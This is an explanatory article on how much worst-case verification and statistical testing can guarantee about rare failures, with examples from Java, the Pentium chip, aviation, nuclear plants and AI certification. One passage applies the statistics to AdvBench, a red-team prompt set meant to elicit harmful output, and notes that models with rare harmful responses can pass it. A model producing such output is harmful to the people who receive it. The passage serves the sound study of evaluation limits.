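# Computing Worst Cases or Sampling for Them: What Each Can Guarantee About Rare Failures

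## What is the difference between computing a worst case and sampling for it?

There are two basic ways to find out whether a program, a chip or a neural network can go wrong. One is to run it on a number of inputs, often random ones, and count the failures. The other is to analyse how it works and derive a worst-case bound, which is a limit on something like running time or rounding error that holds for every input in a stated set, including those nobody has run. The two methods can lead to very different conclusions about the same system when failures are rare, but the choice hardly matters when failures are common, since a few hundred runs will turn one up.

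Java's Math.abs function, which returns the absolute value of a whole number, illustrates three basic terms. Its *input set*, meaning the inputs that a claim covers, is all 2^32 (4,294,967,296) 32-bit signed integers, from −2,147,483,648 to 2,147,483,647. A *specification* is a precise statement of what counts as correct behaviour, which in this example is that the result is never negative. In a September 2006 post on the blog of FindBugs, a tool that scans Java code for bugs, Bill Pugh pointed out that Math.abs violates this specification on exactly one input. The range includes −2,147,483,648 but not +2,147,483,648, so the function returns the smallest integer unchanged, still negative. That integer is a *counterexample*, a specific input that violates the specification.

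Whether this counts as a bug depends on the specification. Pugh called it "just dangerous", because no 32-bit answer would have been right. But programmers often use Math.abs to turn a hash code (a number computed from an item to decide where to store it) into a position in a table, and a negative position typically crashes the program. Pugh's tool found the pattern nine times in BEA WebLogic 9.0 and ten times in IBM WebSphere 6.0.3, both commercial server products. OpenJDK, the open-source project behind Java, later proposed versions of the function that stop with an error instead, in *add Math.absExact*.

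Testing also requires a way to decide whether an observed output is a failure, which is called a *test oracle*. In *The Oracle Problem in Software Testing*, Barr, Harman and colleagues trace the term to William Howden's work of 1978. For Math.abs, the oracle only has to check the sign, but most programs are harder to judge. Mughal and Bilal (2026), in *LLM-Based Test Oracles*, give the example of a leap-year function run on 1900, where the oracle needs a source for the fact that 1900 was not a leap year. Some testers treat the existing code as the authority and check that its outputs stay the same. Such an oracle would pass Math.abs on the smallest integer every time, even though the result is negative, so a million passes would be little evidence that the function is correct.

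### Two claims that sound alike

Suppose a tester has finished work on some system and wants to report the result. The report could contain either of these:

- **Worst-case claim:** no input in this set fails.
- **Statistical claim:** at most a fraction *p* of inputs fails, with 95% confidence.

*How Often Does Your Program Fail?* (Ray and Thakkar, 2026) explains the difference using the failure set *F*, which contains every input on which the program breaks its specification. The worst-case claim is that *F* is empty. The statistical claim is that the *failure probability* is at most some bound. The failure probability is the chance that one input drawn from a distribution *D* is in *F*, where *D* assigns each input its chance of occurring.

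The 95% means that if the tester repeated the whole campaign many times and calculated a bound each time, the bound would be true in at least 95% of the campaigns. It does not mean that the system has a 95% chance of being free of failures. If a million random tests all pass, the bound on the failure rate is about three in a million (roughly three divided by the number of tests). On a 32-bit input set with all values equally likely, nearly 13,000 values could still fail within that bound.

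One genuine failure refutes the worst-case claim, whatever the other runs showed, but it need not refute the statistical claim, though the tester will usually have to state a larger *p*. Ray and Thakkar stress that a counterexample alone doesn't show how often failures occur. They imagine an airliner's terrain warning system that sounds too late for one combination of altitude, descent rate and terrain. The fault is certain, but a certification authority still needs to know how often a fleet encounters that combination.

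No number of passes on random inputs can prove that a system never fails, because the random draws could have missed a bad input. This is the reasoning behind Dijkstra's (1970) well-known statement in *Notes on Structured Programming* that testing can show the presence of bugs but never their absence. Passes do amount to a proof if the input set is finite and the tester tries every input, an exception explained in the newsletter essay *Testing can show the presence of bugs but not the absence*.

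### One bad value among 4.29 billion

A tester who doesn't know that Math.abs fails on the smallest integer might draw inputs uniformly at random from all *N* = 4,294,967,296 values. One draw misses the bad value with probability 1 − 1/*N*, so *n* independent draws all miss it with probability (1 − 1/*N*)^*n*, or very nearly e^(−*n*/*N*). For a million draws, *n*/*N* is about 0.00023, and the chance of seeing no failure is 99.98%.

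To have a 95% chance of hitting the bad value, the tester must reduce e^(−*n*/*N*) to 0.05. That takes *n* = *N* × ln 20, or about 12.9 billion draws, which is three times as many as trying every value once. Random sampling needs the extra draws because it repeats values. After *N* draws, the tester has seen only about 63% of the values, many of them more than once.

A tester who never repeats a value does better. The chance of a miss after *n* distinct values is exactly 1 − *n*/*N*, which falls linearly and reaches zero only when all *N* values have been tried.

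| Tests run | Chance of missing the bad value, random draws | Chance of missing it, no value repeated |
|---|---|---|
| 1 million | 99.98% | 99.98% |
| 1 billion | 79.2% | 76.7% |
| 4.08 billion | 38.7% | 5.0% |
| 4,294,967,296 | 36.8% | 0 |
| 12.9 billion | 5.0% | – |

For a function this small, testing every input is the sensible choice. At a million calls a second, that takes 72 minutes and gives certainty, whereas random sampling takes about three and a half hours to reach 95% certainty.

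Testing every case becomes impractical when there is a second input. Dijkstra's example was a circuit at his university in Eindhoven that multiplied two 27-bit integers. There are 2^54 possible pairs, and at some tens of microseconds each, testing them all would have taken more than 10,000 years. The multiplier would therefore perform almost none of its possible multiplications before it was scrapped. Dijkstra still insisted that all of them be right, because nobody knows in advance which few the machine will have to perform, and because a programmer who writes "the product" wants to stop thinking about particular values.

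Dijkstra argued there, and again in *On the reliability of programs*, that the solution is to stop treating the machine as a black box and use its internal structure to show that if certain cases work, all the others must too. Even the little structure in Math.abs is enough. The function returns non-negative numbers unchanged, so those inputs are safe. It flips the sign of negative numbers, and the result fits in 32 bits for every value from −2,147,483,647 to −1. The only remaining input, −2,147,483,648, fails. This reasoning covers all 4.29 billion inputs and finds a failure that a million random tests would almost certainly miss. Enumeration and interval methods do the same kind of work mechanically, on programs that nobody could check by hand.

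Soundness and completeness describe how far one can trust such a mechanical analysis. *No Soundness in the Real World* (2025) defines a method as *sound* if everything it certifies is true, and as *complete* if it certifies everything that is true. A sound method therefore never declares something safe if it can fail. A complete method, given enough time, always ends with either a proof or a counterexample, which is how *E-Globe* (2026) describes complete verifiers for neural networks.

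Soundness alone is easy to achieve, since a tool that answered "don't know" to every question would be sound. Real tools give that answer less often, but they still give it sometimes. Many of them compute an over-approximation, a set that contains every possible output and perhaps some impossible ones. If everything in that set meets the specification, so does the system. If something in it does not, the system may be unable to produce that output, and the tool is in what *FAME* (2026) calls a "don't know" state. The newsletter essay on Dijkstra's line gives an example from Dafny, a programming language with a built-in prover. The prover warned of an error that could occur only with an empty list, even though the program had just found an element in the list.

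Random testing has the opposite strengths and weaknesses. Declaring a function safe after a million passing tests is unsound, and would be wrong about Math.abs 99.98% of the time. But any failure a test finds is real, provided the oracle is right. The essay emphasizes that a little testing may find a true bug, while a little proving often yields nothing usable.

### Where the failure probability comes from

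The Math.abs calculation treated all values as equally likely. A different choice would have given a different *p* for the same code. The division error in Intel's Pentium chip, which became public in late 1994, shows how large the difference can be. Five entries were missing from a table inside the chip, so it divided certain pairs of numbers slightly wrongly. Intel assumed that every bit pattern was equally likely and calculated a rate of one error in about nine billion divisions. According to Microprocessor Report (1994), more than a trillion test cases agreed with that figure. Intel also assumed that a spreadsheet user does 1,000 divisions a day, and estimated one error in 27,000 years.

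IBM Research (1994) simulated sums with dollars and cents instead. The divisors at risk had a long run of 1s in binary, and ordinary decimal arithmetic produces such numbers surprisingly often. For example, 4.1 − 1.1 comes out in binary as a number just short of 3, with that pattern. IBM assumed that one divisor in 1,000 was at risk and that, given such a divisor, one numerator in 100,000 would trigger the error, or one error in 100 million divisions. A user doing 4.2 million divisions a day would meet one every 24 days. These assumptions were rough, and IBM conceded that a given user might see far more errors or none. Still, it is hard to dispute that numbers like these raise the error rate. In *Anatomy of the Pentium Bug*, Pratt (2005) subtracted a millionth from small integers before dividing them, and got a noticeable error about once in 400 divisions.

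The failure set stayed the same, but changing the distribution changed *p* by a factor of more than 20 million. Intel's trillion tests gave a good estimate of *p* for the distribution they sampled from. Another trillion would have made that estimate more precise, but no closer to the failure rate for someone working with prices.

Any random test generator has some distribution built into it, so a tester who leaves the choice to software is still using one. *Complexity Theory of Randomised Testing* (Yu, Tan and colleagues, 2026) describes a simple generator of whole numbers that flips a coin before each binary digit to decide whether to go on. It can produce any number, but it rarely produces long ones. The bit pattern of the smallest 32-bit integer needs 32 digits, and the generator produces it about once in 28 billion billion draws, compared with once in 4.29 billion when all patterns are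 equally likely.

The natural remedy is to draw tests from the *operational distribution*, which describes how often each input occurs in real use. This is good advice when testers know that distribution, but checking a guess about it can be as hard as the original problem. *Testable Testing* (2026) notes that the number of samples needed to confirm that *n*-bit inputs are uniformly distributed grows exponentially with *n*.

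All of this assumes that inputs arrive by chance, but an adversary chooses them. Watson's *Bug 568416*, a fix to the Eclipse programming environment, addresses another failure caused by applying Math.abs to a hash code. It explains that one string in 2^32 has the hash code that triggers the failure, so a random string would trigger it with a probability of about one in 4.29 billion. It also lists a few of these strings, including "polygenelubricants", and anyone who types that word will trigger the failure every time.

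If the failure set contains any input, an opponent can choose a distribution that puts all its weight there, making *p* equal to 1. Only an empty failure set keeps *p* at 0 under every distribution. A small *p* therefore offers protection only as long as the opponent is no better at finding failing inputs than the tester was. That is a poor assumption when the opponent can read the code, so the relevant claim in that case is the worst-case one.

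### Three kinds of method

**Deterministic verification** establishes that a property holds for every input in a stated set. The guarantee involves no input distribution or confidence level. *SAVER* (Sivaramakrishnan, Pilipovsky and colleagues, 2024) describes it as binary, which makes deterministic verification the method for worst-case safety.

**Probabilistic verification** also analyses the system, but it bounds the probability of failure under a stated input distribution. The analyst derives mathematically how randomness in the input affects the output, so the bound can be free of sampling error. It may not hold if real inputs follow a different distribution.

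**Testing** runs the system on samples and infers a bound on the failure probability that holds with a stated confidence. *Certifying the Full YOLO Pipeline* (Liu, Chi and colleagues, 2026) calls this "probably approximately correct" verification, while Sivaramakrishnan and colleagues classify it as probabilistic verification. Testers need no access to the system's internals, so they can test systems far too large to analyse.

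## How much confidence does a run of tests without failure give?

A tester runs a system on *n* inputs, each a fresh and independent draw from the distribution *D*, and sees no failure. If the failure probability is *p*, one run passes with probability 1 − *p*, and all *n* pass with probability (1 − *p*)^*n*. A large *p* would make a clean record very unlikely. So the tester picks a small number α, say 0.05, and rules out every *p* that would have produced a clean record with a probability below α. The largest *p* that survives solves

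(1 − *p*)^*n* = α, or *p* = 1 − α^(1/*n*).

For small *p*, ln(1 − *p*) is almost exactly −*p*, so the bound is approximately ln(1/α)/*n*. This gives 3/*n* at 95% confidence (α = 0.05, ln 20 ≈ 3.00) and 4.6/*n* at 99% confidence (α = 0.01, ln 100 ≈ 4.61). The confidence level is 1 − α because, if the true *p* is above the bound, the chance that all *n* tests pass is less than α. A tester who always uses this method will therefore state a false bound in less than a fraction α of campaigns.

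Statisticians call the 95% version the *rule of three*. In *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995) recommended it to surgeons reporting a complication-free series of more than 30 patients. For smaller series, 3/*n* is slightly too high. For 0 events in 20 trials it gives 0.15, while *Refuse, Decompose, Refresh* (2026) gives an exact limit of 0.139.

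### The exact interval

The usual textbook interval, the observed rate plus or minus about two standard errors, is useless when there are no failures, because both the rate and its standard error are zero. The *Clopper-Pearson interval* avoids this by using the binomial distribution directly, which gives the probability of each number of failures in *n* runs. *CORE-RL* (2026), which applies the interval to control software trained by trial and error, defines the upper limit after *k* failures as the *p* at which *k* or fewer failures would have probability α. For *k* = 0, this gives the equation above.

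The formula also applies when some tests fail. At 95% confidence, the limit rises from 3.0/*n* with no failures to about 4.7/*n* with one and 6.3/*n* with two. One failure in a million tests therefore raises the limit from 3.0 to 4.7 per million, as long as the tester fixed the number of tests beforehand and did not change the system afterwards.

After *n* tests without failure, statistical software often reports an upper limit of 3.7/*n* on *p* instead of 3/*n*, because it uses a two-sided 95% interval. That interval splits its 5% risk of error equally between a lower and an upper limit. The upper limit gets only 2.5%, or 1 in 40, which makes it about ln(40)/*n*, or 3.69/*n*. With zero failures the lower limit is 0 and can't be wrong, so its 2.5% goes unused. The one-sided limit of 3/*n* is the better choice for a tester who only wants to know how high *p* could be.

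### What a tighter bound costs

The number of clean tests needed depends on how small a *p* the tester wants to claim and with what confidence. *R-BED* (2026), a framework for evaluating AI systems, lists 29, 299 and 2,995 clean trials for the first three rows of the 95% column below. The other entries follow from the same equation.

| Failure probability to rule out | 95% confidence | 99% confidence | 99.9% confidence |
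|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10 | 29 | 44 | 66 |
| 1 in 100 | 299 | 459 | 688 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 2,995 | 4,603 | 6,905 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 29,956 | 46,050 | 69,075 |
| 1 in a million | 3.0 million | 4.6 million | 6.9 million |
| 1 in a billion | 3.0 billion | 4.6 billion | 6.9 billion |

A target failure probability ten times smaller requires ten times as many tests, but each step to the right in the table requires only about 50% more, because the number of tests is proportional to log(1/α). Going from 95% to 99.9% confidence takes 2.3 times as many tests, whether the target is one in ten or one in a billion.

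Small test sets give little assurance about the rare failures in the table's lower rows. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026) applies the formula to AdvBench, a public set of 520 prompts that try to get harmful output from a language model. If a model passes every prompt, the upper bound on its failure probability is 0.57%, or one in 174. A model that fails on one such prompt in 1,000 would still pass every prompt 59% of the time, and one that fails on one in 10,000 would do so 95% of the time.

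Whether the bound is low enough also depends on how much the system will be used. After a million clean tests, *p* may still be as high as three in a million, and a billion uses at that rate would bring 3,000 failures on average. The true number could be far smaller. Math.abs, with its one bad input in 4.29 billion, would also pass a million random tests almost every time, but a billion random calls would hit the bad input only 0.23 times on average. A tester can't tell from the tests alone which of these failure rates a system has. To show with 95% confidence that the expected number of failures in a billion uses is below one, a tester needs three billion clean tests, three times as many as the uses.

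### A billion flying hours

For a system that runs continuously, hours of operation replace the number of tests. If failures occur at a constant rate of λ per hour, the chance of *t* hours without one is e^(−λ*t*), so observing no failures in *t* hours gives λ ≤ 3/*t* at 95% confidence.

The best-known target of this kind is civil aviation's requirement of fewer than 10^-9 catastrophic failure conditions per flying hour. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, point out that this rate still leaves a probability of about 0.1 of one such failure in a fleet of 1,000 aircraft over 30 years. (This implies about 3,300 flying hours per aircraft per year.) They consider the requirement reasonable because an aircraft carries many critical systems. Demonstrating it with the rule of three would take 3 billion failure-free hours, or about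 340,000 years on one copy of the system.

In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, Butler and Finelli (1993) calculated the expected test time before a first failure for a stricter target, a failure probability of 10^-9 over a ten-hour flight. A system that just meets this target fails once in 10 billion hours on average. The expected wait for the first failure is 1.14 million years with one copy on test, and 114 years with 10,000 copies. They add that the equipment is so expensive that budgets rarely allow more than ten copies.

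Most of their paper considers possible ways to avoid this problem. One is to test the system faster than it runs in service. If a system receives one input a day in service and testers can run each input in a tenth of a second, testing would take only 1.3 years. But a flight control system handles ten or more inputs a second in service, so faster testing would save little time, and checking whether an output is correct often takes longer than producing it.

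Testers can also record how the failure rate falls as programmers remove bugs, then fit a curve to try to predict when the rate will be low enough. Butler and Finelli tried this on data from six experimental programs. For one of them, programmers would have to remove 23 bugs, according to the curve, and finding the last bug alone would take about 340,000 years, even if the curve stayed accurate that far beyond the data.

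The idea they take most seriously is to have separate teams write three versions of the program and let the versions vote. If each version fails on one input in a million, and they fail independently, two of them fail together on about three inputs in a trillion. John Knight and Nancy Leveson tested the assumption of independence by running 27 versions of one program on a million inputs, and found far more joint failures than it predicts. Testing also can't establish independence at the level required. Suppose single versions fail once in 100,000 hours and two fail together once in 10 million hours. A hundred years of testing would probably show no joint failure. Anyone who then assumed independence would calculate a system failure rate of 3 × 10^-10 per hour, when the true rate was over 300 times higher.

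These arguments limit what people can know before a system goes into service, but they provide little evidence of how reliable it is. Littlewood (2000), in *The Problems of Assessing Software Reliability*, accepts that the service records of recent airliners support the claims their makers made in advance. But he attributes this to competent engineering judgement, which has failed in other cases, such as the Ariane 5 rocket. Littlewood and Strigini report that the aviation guidelines of the time set no numerical limit for software errors, on the grounds that no available method could give enough confidence in one, and prescribed good development practice instead.

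### Targets that testing can reach

Many safety targets are much less demanding. The primary protection system of Sizewell B, a nuclear power station in England, runs about 100,000 lines of code. It has to act only when the reactor moves outside its safe range, so its target is a probability of failure per demand. According to Littlewood, it takes about 4,600 failure-free demands to have 99% confidence that this probability is 10^-3 or lower, and about 46,000 for 10^-4. At one simulated demand a minute, the tests would take about three days and a month, respectively.

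The Sizewell claim shows that running many tests is not enough. The original requirement was 10^-4. The assessors had extensive automated analysis of the code and the results of intensive testing, but the test cases did not statistically represent real demands, so the formula did not apply. Experts weighed the evidence informally and agreed that it supported 10^-3 but not 10^-4. A new review of the safety case for the whole plant found that 10^-3 was sufficient. After licensing, engineers ran a statistical test on the scale that 10^-4 requires.

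British nuclear guidelines went further and barred assessors from assuming a failure probability below 10^-4 per demand for safety-critical software. Plant designers who need a lower probability have to add a separate safety system. Littlewood and Strigini see this as one of the few honest solutions, because it keeps the reliability required of the software at a level someone can check.

### What the formula assumes

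The derivation assumes that the tests are independent draws, but overlapping tests are not independent. The assumption is plausible for a protection system that returns to the same initial state after each demand, but much less plausible for software that carries state over from earlier runs. *The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically Independent Tests in Bayesian Software Reliability Assessments* (Salako and Zhao, 2022) derives conservative bounds that allow for doubt about independence.

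Ladkin (2015), in *Some Practical Issues in Statistically Evaluating Critical Software*, describes a customer who wants to run a safety function on an existing operating system and has logs of 100 million hours without failure. The function may fail at most once in 10 million hours, so the logs cover more than enough hours. Ladkin objects that an operating system's behaviour can depend on everything that has happened since it started, so one test is a whole session from start-up to shutdown, with all its inputs and their timing. Such a session hardly ever repeats, and he can't see how anyone would show that future sessions follow the same distribution as past ones.

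The tests must also come from the operational distribution, and even a small departure from it can invalidate the result. Some critical software has a maintenance mode, in which it stops doing its normal job, and enters it only on one particular combination of inputs. The manufacturer's logs will usually contain no instance of this. Ladkin notes that if a customer's plant occasionally produces that combination, the software will fail there, even though the two input distributions differ at only one point. More generally, according to Kaur, a record without failures under one distribution places no limit on failures under another unless the tester can justify an assumption that links the two. Testers who know how the distribution has shifted can sometimes correct for it, and *Estimating the probability of failure when testing reveals no failures* gives formulas for doing so.

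A program can have inputs that nobody has listed. In another of Ladkin's cases, a developer assured assessors that a program did not use GPS signals. The assessors switched on a GPS jammer, and the program soon stopped working properly.

Finally, the system must stay the same. A repair can introduce a new fault, which could be arbitrarily bad. Littlewood cautiously advises treating the repaired program as a new one and counting only the tests passed since the last change, so a team that fixes a bug after 4,000 clean demands would restart its count at zero.

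### When the oracle misses failures

Everything so far also assumes that the tester recognises every failure. Suppose instead that the test oracle catches only a fraction *d* of them. A single test then produces a recorded failure with probability *pd*, and a clean record means (1 − *pd*)^*n* ≥ α for every *p* that the tester can't rule out. The bound becomes

*p* ≤ 3/(*nd*) at 95% confidence.

An oracle that catches half of all failures doubles the upper bound on the failure rate, and one that catches a tenth multiplies it by ten. A million passing tests with the weaker oracle therefore give the same bound as 100,000 with a perfect one. If the oracle catches no failures (*d* = 0), the tests give no bound, as when a tester checks Math.abs against its own earlier outputs.

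More tests can make up for a low *d* if the tester knows its value, but usually it is a guess. In *The Effect of Imperfect Error Detection on Reliability Assessment*, Ammann, Brilliant and Knight (1992) found that testing with an imperfect oracle can still bound *p* at very low values, but that confidence in the bound may hit a ceiling unless the tester makes very strong assumptions about the oracle. For example, suppose there is a 5% chance that the oracle can't detect the one kind of fault the program has. If it can't, every test will appear to pass, so running more tests does nothing to remove that 5%. Ammann and colleagues conclude that this kind of testing suits situations that don't call for very high confidence.

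### Starting from a prior belief

Most people want to know the probability that this particular system is safe, which a confidence level does not give. Bayesian statistics does, but it requires a *prior*, a distribution that describes what the assessor believed about *p* before the tests.

A common choice is the uniform prior, which treats all values of *p* from 0 to 1 as equally plausible. After *n* tests without failure, it puts 95% of the probability below about 3/(*n* + 1), which is nearly the same as the rule of three. But this agreement depends on the choice of prior. *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero-Numerator Problems* (Winkler, Smith and Fryback, 2002) compares the uniform prior with others that statisticians use to express ignorance. One of these, the Jeffreys prior, gives a limit of about 1.9/*n*, and others can bring the limit as close to zero as one likes. These priors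 would give nearly the same answer if the data contained many failures, but they can give very different answers when there are none.

Winkler and colleagues' main example is a contrast agent, a substance that makes tissue visible on X-rays. The established agent causes a serious reaction in 15 of every 10,000 patients, and a new one has caused none in 167. The rule of three gives a 95% upper limit of 1.8% on the new agent's risk, twelve times the old agent's risk. But a uniform prior assumes even odds, before any data, that the new agent harms more than half of patients, which no doctor would have believed. Winkler and colleagues instead use a prior with an average of 0.15%, the old agent's risk, and a 95% chance that the new risk is below 0.75%. The same 167 patients then give a 95% limit of 0.11%, about a sixteenth of the rule-of-three figure.

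Most of that improvement comes from the prior, and for very low targets nearly all of it does. Littlewood and Strigini show that, with a flat prior on the failure rate, a system that has run for *t*₀ hours without failure survives another *t* hours with probability *t*₀/(*t*₀ + *t*). It therefore has an even chance of running for another *t*₀ hours, so an assessor needs a billion hours without failure to have even odds of a billion more. They also work out what prior an assessor would need to conclude, after 1,000 hours without failure, that the system has an even chance of lasting a million. In one of their examples, that prior already gave the system a 46% chance before any test. An assessor may have good grounds for such optimism, or even for some belief that the system has no faults, but 1,000 hours of testing add very little to it.

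Winkler and colleagues also warn against treating an upper limit as the cautious choice in every calculation. The newborn daughter of one of them was the first baby to test positive in a screening programme for rare metabolic disorders, after some 13,000 correct negatives. Taking 3/13,000 as the test's false-alarm rate gives a 1.8% chance that she had the disorder. Their best estimate of the rate, one in 14,000, gives 5.3%, so using the upper limit made the alarm look less serious than it was. Combining several upper limits causes the opposite distortion. *Estimating Risk when Zero Events have been Observed* points out that their pessimism compounds, which makes the result more pessimistic than the stated 5% implies.

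### A proposal to certify AI systems by sampling

Laws such as the EU AI Act require developers of high-risk AI systems to show that their systems are safe enough, but no major framework states a permissible failure rate. *Bounding the Black Box* (Levy and Perl, 2026) proposes a two-stage process to fill this gap. First, a public authority sets the acceptable failure probability and the range of disturbances that the system must withstand. The developer then samples the system's behaviour and calculates an upper bound on its failure rate. The system is certified only if that bound is within the limit. Testers don't need access to the system's internals, but they must sample again after any material update.

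Separating the two stages is sensible, since how much risk to accept is a political question. The difficulty is in the sampling. The tool, RoMA, takes one input, such as a photograph of a pedestrian, and generates many slightly disturbed copies. For each copy, it records the highest confidence that the network assigns to any wrong answer. It then fits a normal distribution (a bell curve) to these scores, rescaling them first if necessary, and calculates what share of the distribution lies beyond the point that counts as a failure. An extension, gRoMA, averages the results over many inputs.

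Fitting a curve makes it possible to estimate probabilities far below 1/*n*, which counting failures can't do, but the tester has to assume that the curve holds where there is no data. Levy and Perl illustrate the method with an automatic emergency brake and a limit of 10^-9 per operating hour, though they report no measurements for it. In a normal distribution, a probability of 10^-9 corresponds to six standard deviations above the average, and a sample of several thousand scores rarely includes one more than four above. RoMA tests whether the scores look normal, but this test covers only the range where there are scores. Even in that range, the scores sometimes aren't normal, for instance when a language model's input contains random typing errors.

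The method's estimates have been close to exact counts on small problems. In one comparison, it estimated a robustness of 94.44% when the true figure was 94.61%. That is good evidence that it works for common failures, but the error of 0.17 percentage points is more than a million times larger than 10^-9.

For the average over inputs, the proposal uses Hoeffding's inequality, which limits how far a sample average is likely to be from the true average, whatever the distribution. Levy and Perl note that developers can use it to calculate the sample size in advance. A margin of 10^-9 at 99% confidence requires about 2.3 × 10^18 inputs, or 500 million times the 4.6 billion clean tests in the table above. The sampling also gives a probability per disturbed image, whereas the limit applies per hour. At ten images a second, if one misread image counts as a failure, 10^-9 per hour means about 3 ×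 10^-14 per image.

Levy and Perl acknowledge that random sampling may miss a narrow region of catastrophic failures, in which case the method would certify an unsafe system. After *n* tests without a failure, a plain count allows for a missed region of up to 3/*n* of the inputs, since a larger one would have had less than a 5% chance of escaping every test. A curve fitted to the scores outside the region does not allow for a missed region at all.

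## What changes when tests overlap or results are checked repeatedly?

The bounds in the previous section assume that every test is an independent draw and that the tester either sees no failure or fixes the number of tests beforehand. A tester can break these assumptions by collecting many samples that closely resemble one another, checking the results repeatedly while the tests are still running, or trying the same input several times on a system whose output is partly random.

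### Samples that resemble one another

Suppose a pedestrian detector makes no mistakes on 1,000 video clips of 100 frames each. If the 100,000 frames were independent, the rule of three would give an upper limit of 0.003% on the probability of failure per frame. But neighbouring frames show nearly the same scene, so a detector that handles one will probably handle the next.

The *intra-cluster correlation* ρ measures this overlap. It is 0 if the frames in a clip fail independently, and 1 if they always pass or fail together. *When More Sampling Hurts* (2026) gives a short derivation of its effect. In a clip of *m* frames, each frame contributes *p*(1 − *p*) to the variance of the number of failures, and each of the *m*(*m* − 1) ordered pairs of frames adds ρ*p*(1 − *p*). The total is

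*mp*(1 − *p*) × (1 + (*m* − 1)ρ).

The second factor is the *design effect*, a term that *Application of the hierarchical bootstrap to multi-level data in neuroscience* (2020) traces to the statistician Leslie Kish. Dividing the number of samples by the design effect gives the effective sample size. If ρ is 0.5, the design effect for the clips is 1 + 99 × 0.5 = 50.5, so the 100,000 frames have an effective sample size of about 1,980. The upper limit rises to 0.15%, about fifty times the original figure.

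Longer clips would hardly help, because the effective size of a single clip cannot exceed 1/ρ, a limit that also appears in *How Many Human Judgments Are Enough?* (2026). With ρ = 0.5, a clip of any length counts as at most two independent frames. Adding another 1,000 clips, however, would double the effective sample.

Kaur warns that putting the effective sample size into a formula for independent tests is only a heuristic, because the design effect describes the variance and not the chance of a clean record. Kaur recommends a beta-binomial model, in which the failure rate varies smoothly from clip to clip. With ρ = 0.5, that model makes the clean record equivalent to about 5,200 independent frames. If instead a few clips are hard and the detector fails on half the frames in each, the record is equivalent to only about 2,000. The heuristic's figure of 1,980 is close to the lowest that ρ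 = 0.5 allows for rare failures, so the heuristic is conservative here if ρ is right.

A run without failures can't be used to estimate ρ, because every frame has the same result. The correlation between the detector's confidence scores can't be used instead, because the effective sample size depends on the threshold in question. *The Exceedance Design Effect* (2026) explains this dependence and reports an experiment in which the same 1,000 rows of data had an effective sample size of about 217 at the median and 621 at the 95th percentile. The cautious approach is to count clips instead of frames. If 1,000 independently chosen clips contain no failure, with 95% confidence at most 0.3% of all clips contain one, and the share of failing frames can't be higher than that. This limit holds for any ρ and is only twice the limit for ρ = 0.5.

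Some systems receive a continuous stream of inputs that doesn't divide naturally into clips. Salako and Zhao model these with a second parameter λ, the probability that one failure is followed immediately by another. When *p* is small, *n* clean tests in this model count as about *n*(1 − λ) independent ones. If failures come in runs of ten on average, λ is 0.9 and *n* clean tests count as about *n*/10 independent ones. If λ is 1, every result matches the first, so a system that fails on one demand in 10,000 has a 99.99% chance of passing any number of tests.

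Salako and Zhao consider an assessor who gives such correlation only a 5% chance before testing, and calculate the lowest confidence in the system that is compatible with the assessor's beliefs. As clean tests accumulate, this confidence rises, peaks and then falls towards zero. A reliable system would produce a very long clean record, but so would tests that are too easy or an oracle that misses failures.

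Tests of language models often overlap because many prompts are written from one template. Kaur calculates that with 25 prompts per template and a correlation of ρ = 0.1 between their results, the variance is 3.4 times what independent prompts would give (a design effect of 3.4), so the sample is worth only 29% of its nominal size. If an expert writes a hundred prompts, adapting each to the model's last answer, they count as one trial. Overlap is sometimes negligible. *How Many Human Judgments Are Enough?* found that it added almost no variance to votes from Arena, a site where people compare chatbots' answers, because users there rarely repeat a prompt.

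### Checking the results before the tests are finished

A tester who may stop at any point in a run of *n* tests without a failure doesn't need to correct the bound 3/*n* for repeated checking. If the true failure rate is *p*, the bound is false only when *n* is larger than 3/*p*. This requires the system to pass its first 3/*p* tests, which has about a 5% chance of happening however often the tester looks. Decision Science News' *Another rule of three, this one in statistics* checked this by simulation. Even when the count stopped just before the first failure, which gives the lowest possible bound, the bound was true in about 95% of campaigns.

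Extending a test run after a failure increases the risk of error. According to Littlewood and Wright (1997), in *Some conservative stopping rules for the operational testing of safety-critical software*, 99% confidence that the failure probability *p* is at most 10^-3 requires 4,603 tests if none fails, 6,636 if one fails and 8,403 if two fail. Each requirement carries a 1% risk of error if the tester chooses it in advance. But a tester who plans 4,603 tests, then extends the run to 6,636 after one failure and to 8,403 after a second, gives the system three chances to pass. A system with a failure probability of exactly 10^-3 then passes about 2% of the time.

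Armitage, McPherson and Rowe (1969) investigated how quickly such errors build up when researchers repeatedly test accumulating data. The standard example is a comparison of two treatments that are in fact equally good. Pocock (1978), in *Size of cancer clinical trials and stopping rules*, gives these figures for normally distributed measurements:

| Inspections of the accumulating results | Chance of a false finding if each inspection uses a 5% level | Level per inspection that keeps the total at 5% |
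|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 5% |
| 2 | 8% | 2.94% |
| 5 | 14% | 1.58% |
| 10 | 19% | 1.06% |
| 20 | 25% | 0.75% |
| 100 | 37% | – |
| Unlimited | 100% | – |

The false-positive rate grows more slowly than the number of inspections because each inspection includes all the earlier data. It grows even more slowly for pass/fail results, reaching 23% after 100 inspections in *Interim analyses of data as they accumulate in laboratory experimentation*. But a researcher who can keep checking indefinitely can eventually appear to find a difference between any two identical treatments.

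**Dividing α among the inspections** is the simplest remedy. *Continuous Monitoring via Repeated Significance* (2024) explains that this works because the chance of at least one of several errors is never more than the sum of their separate chances. In the example above, the tester could allow 0.5% for a clean run and 0.5% for a run with one failure. The system would then need to complete about 5,300 tests with no failures, or about 7,430 with one. For five inspections of a clinical trial, dividing 5% equally gives 1% each. Pocock's 1.58% is less strict because it accounts for the overlap between inspections. Both methods require researchers to decide in advance how many inspections they will make.

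**Alpha spending** removes that requirement. DeMets and Lan (1994), in *Interim Analysis*, trace it to a heart drug trial whose monitoring board planned seven meetings but stopped the trial after the sixth, almost a year early. The trial's statistical method assumed equal numbers of deaths between meetings, but the board met on calendar dates, and nobody knew how to adjust the method for an extra meeting.

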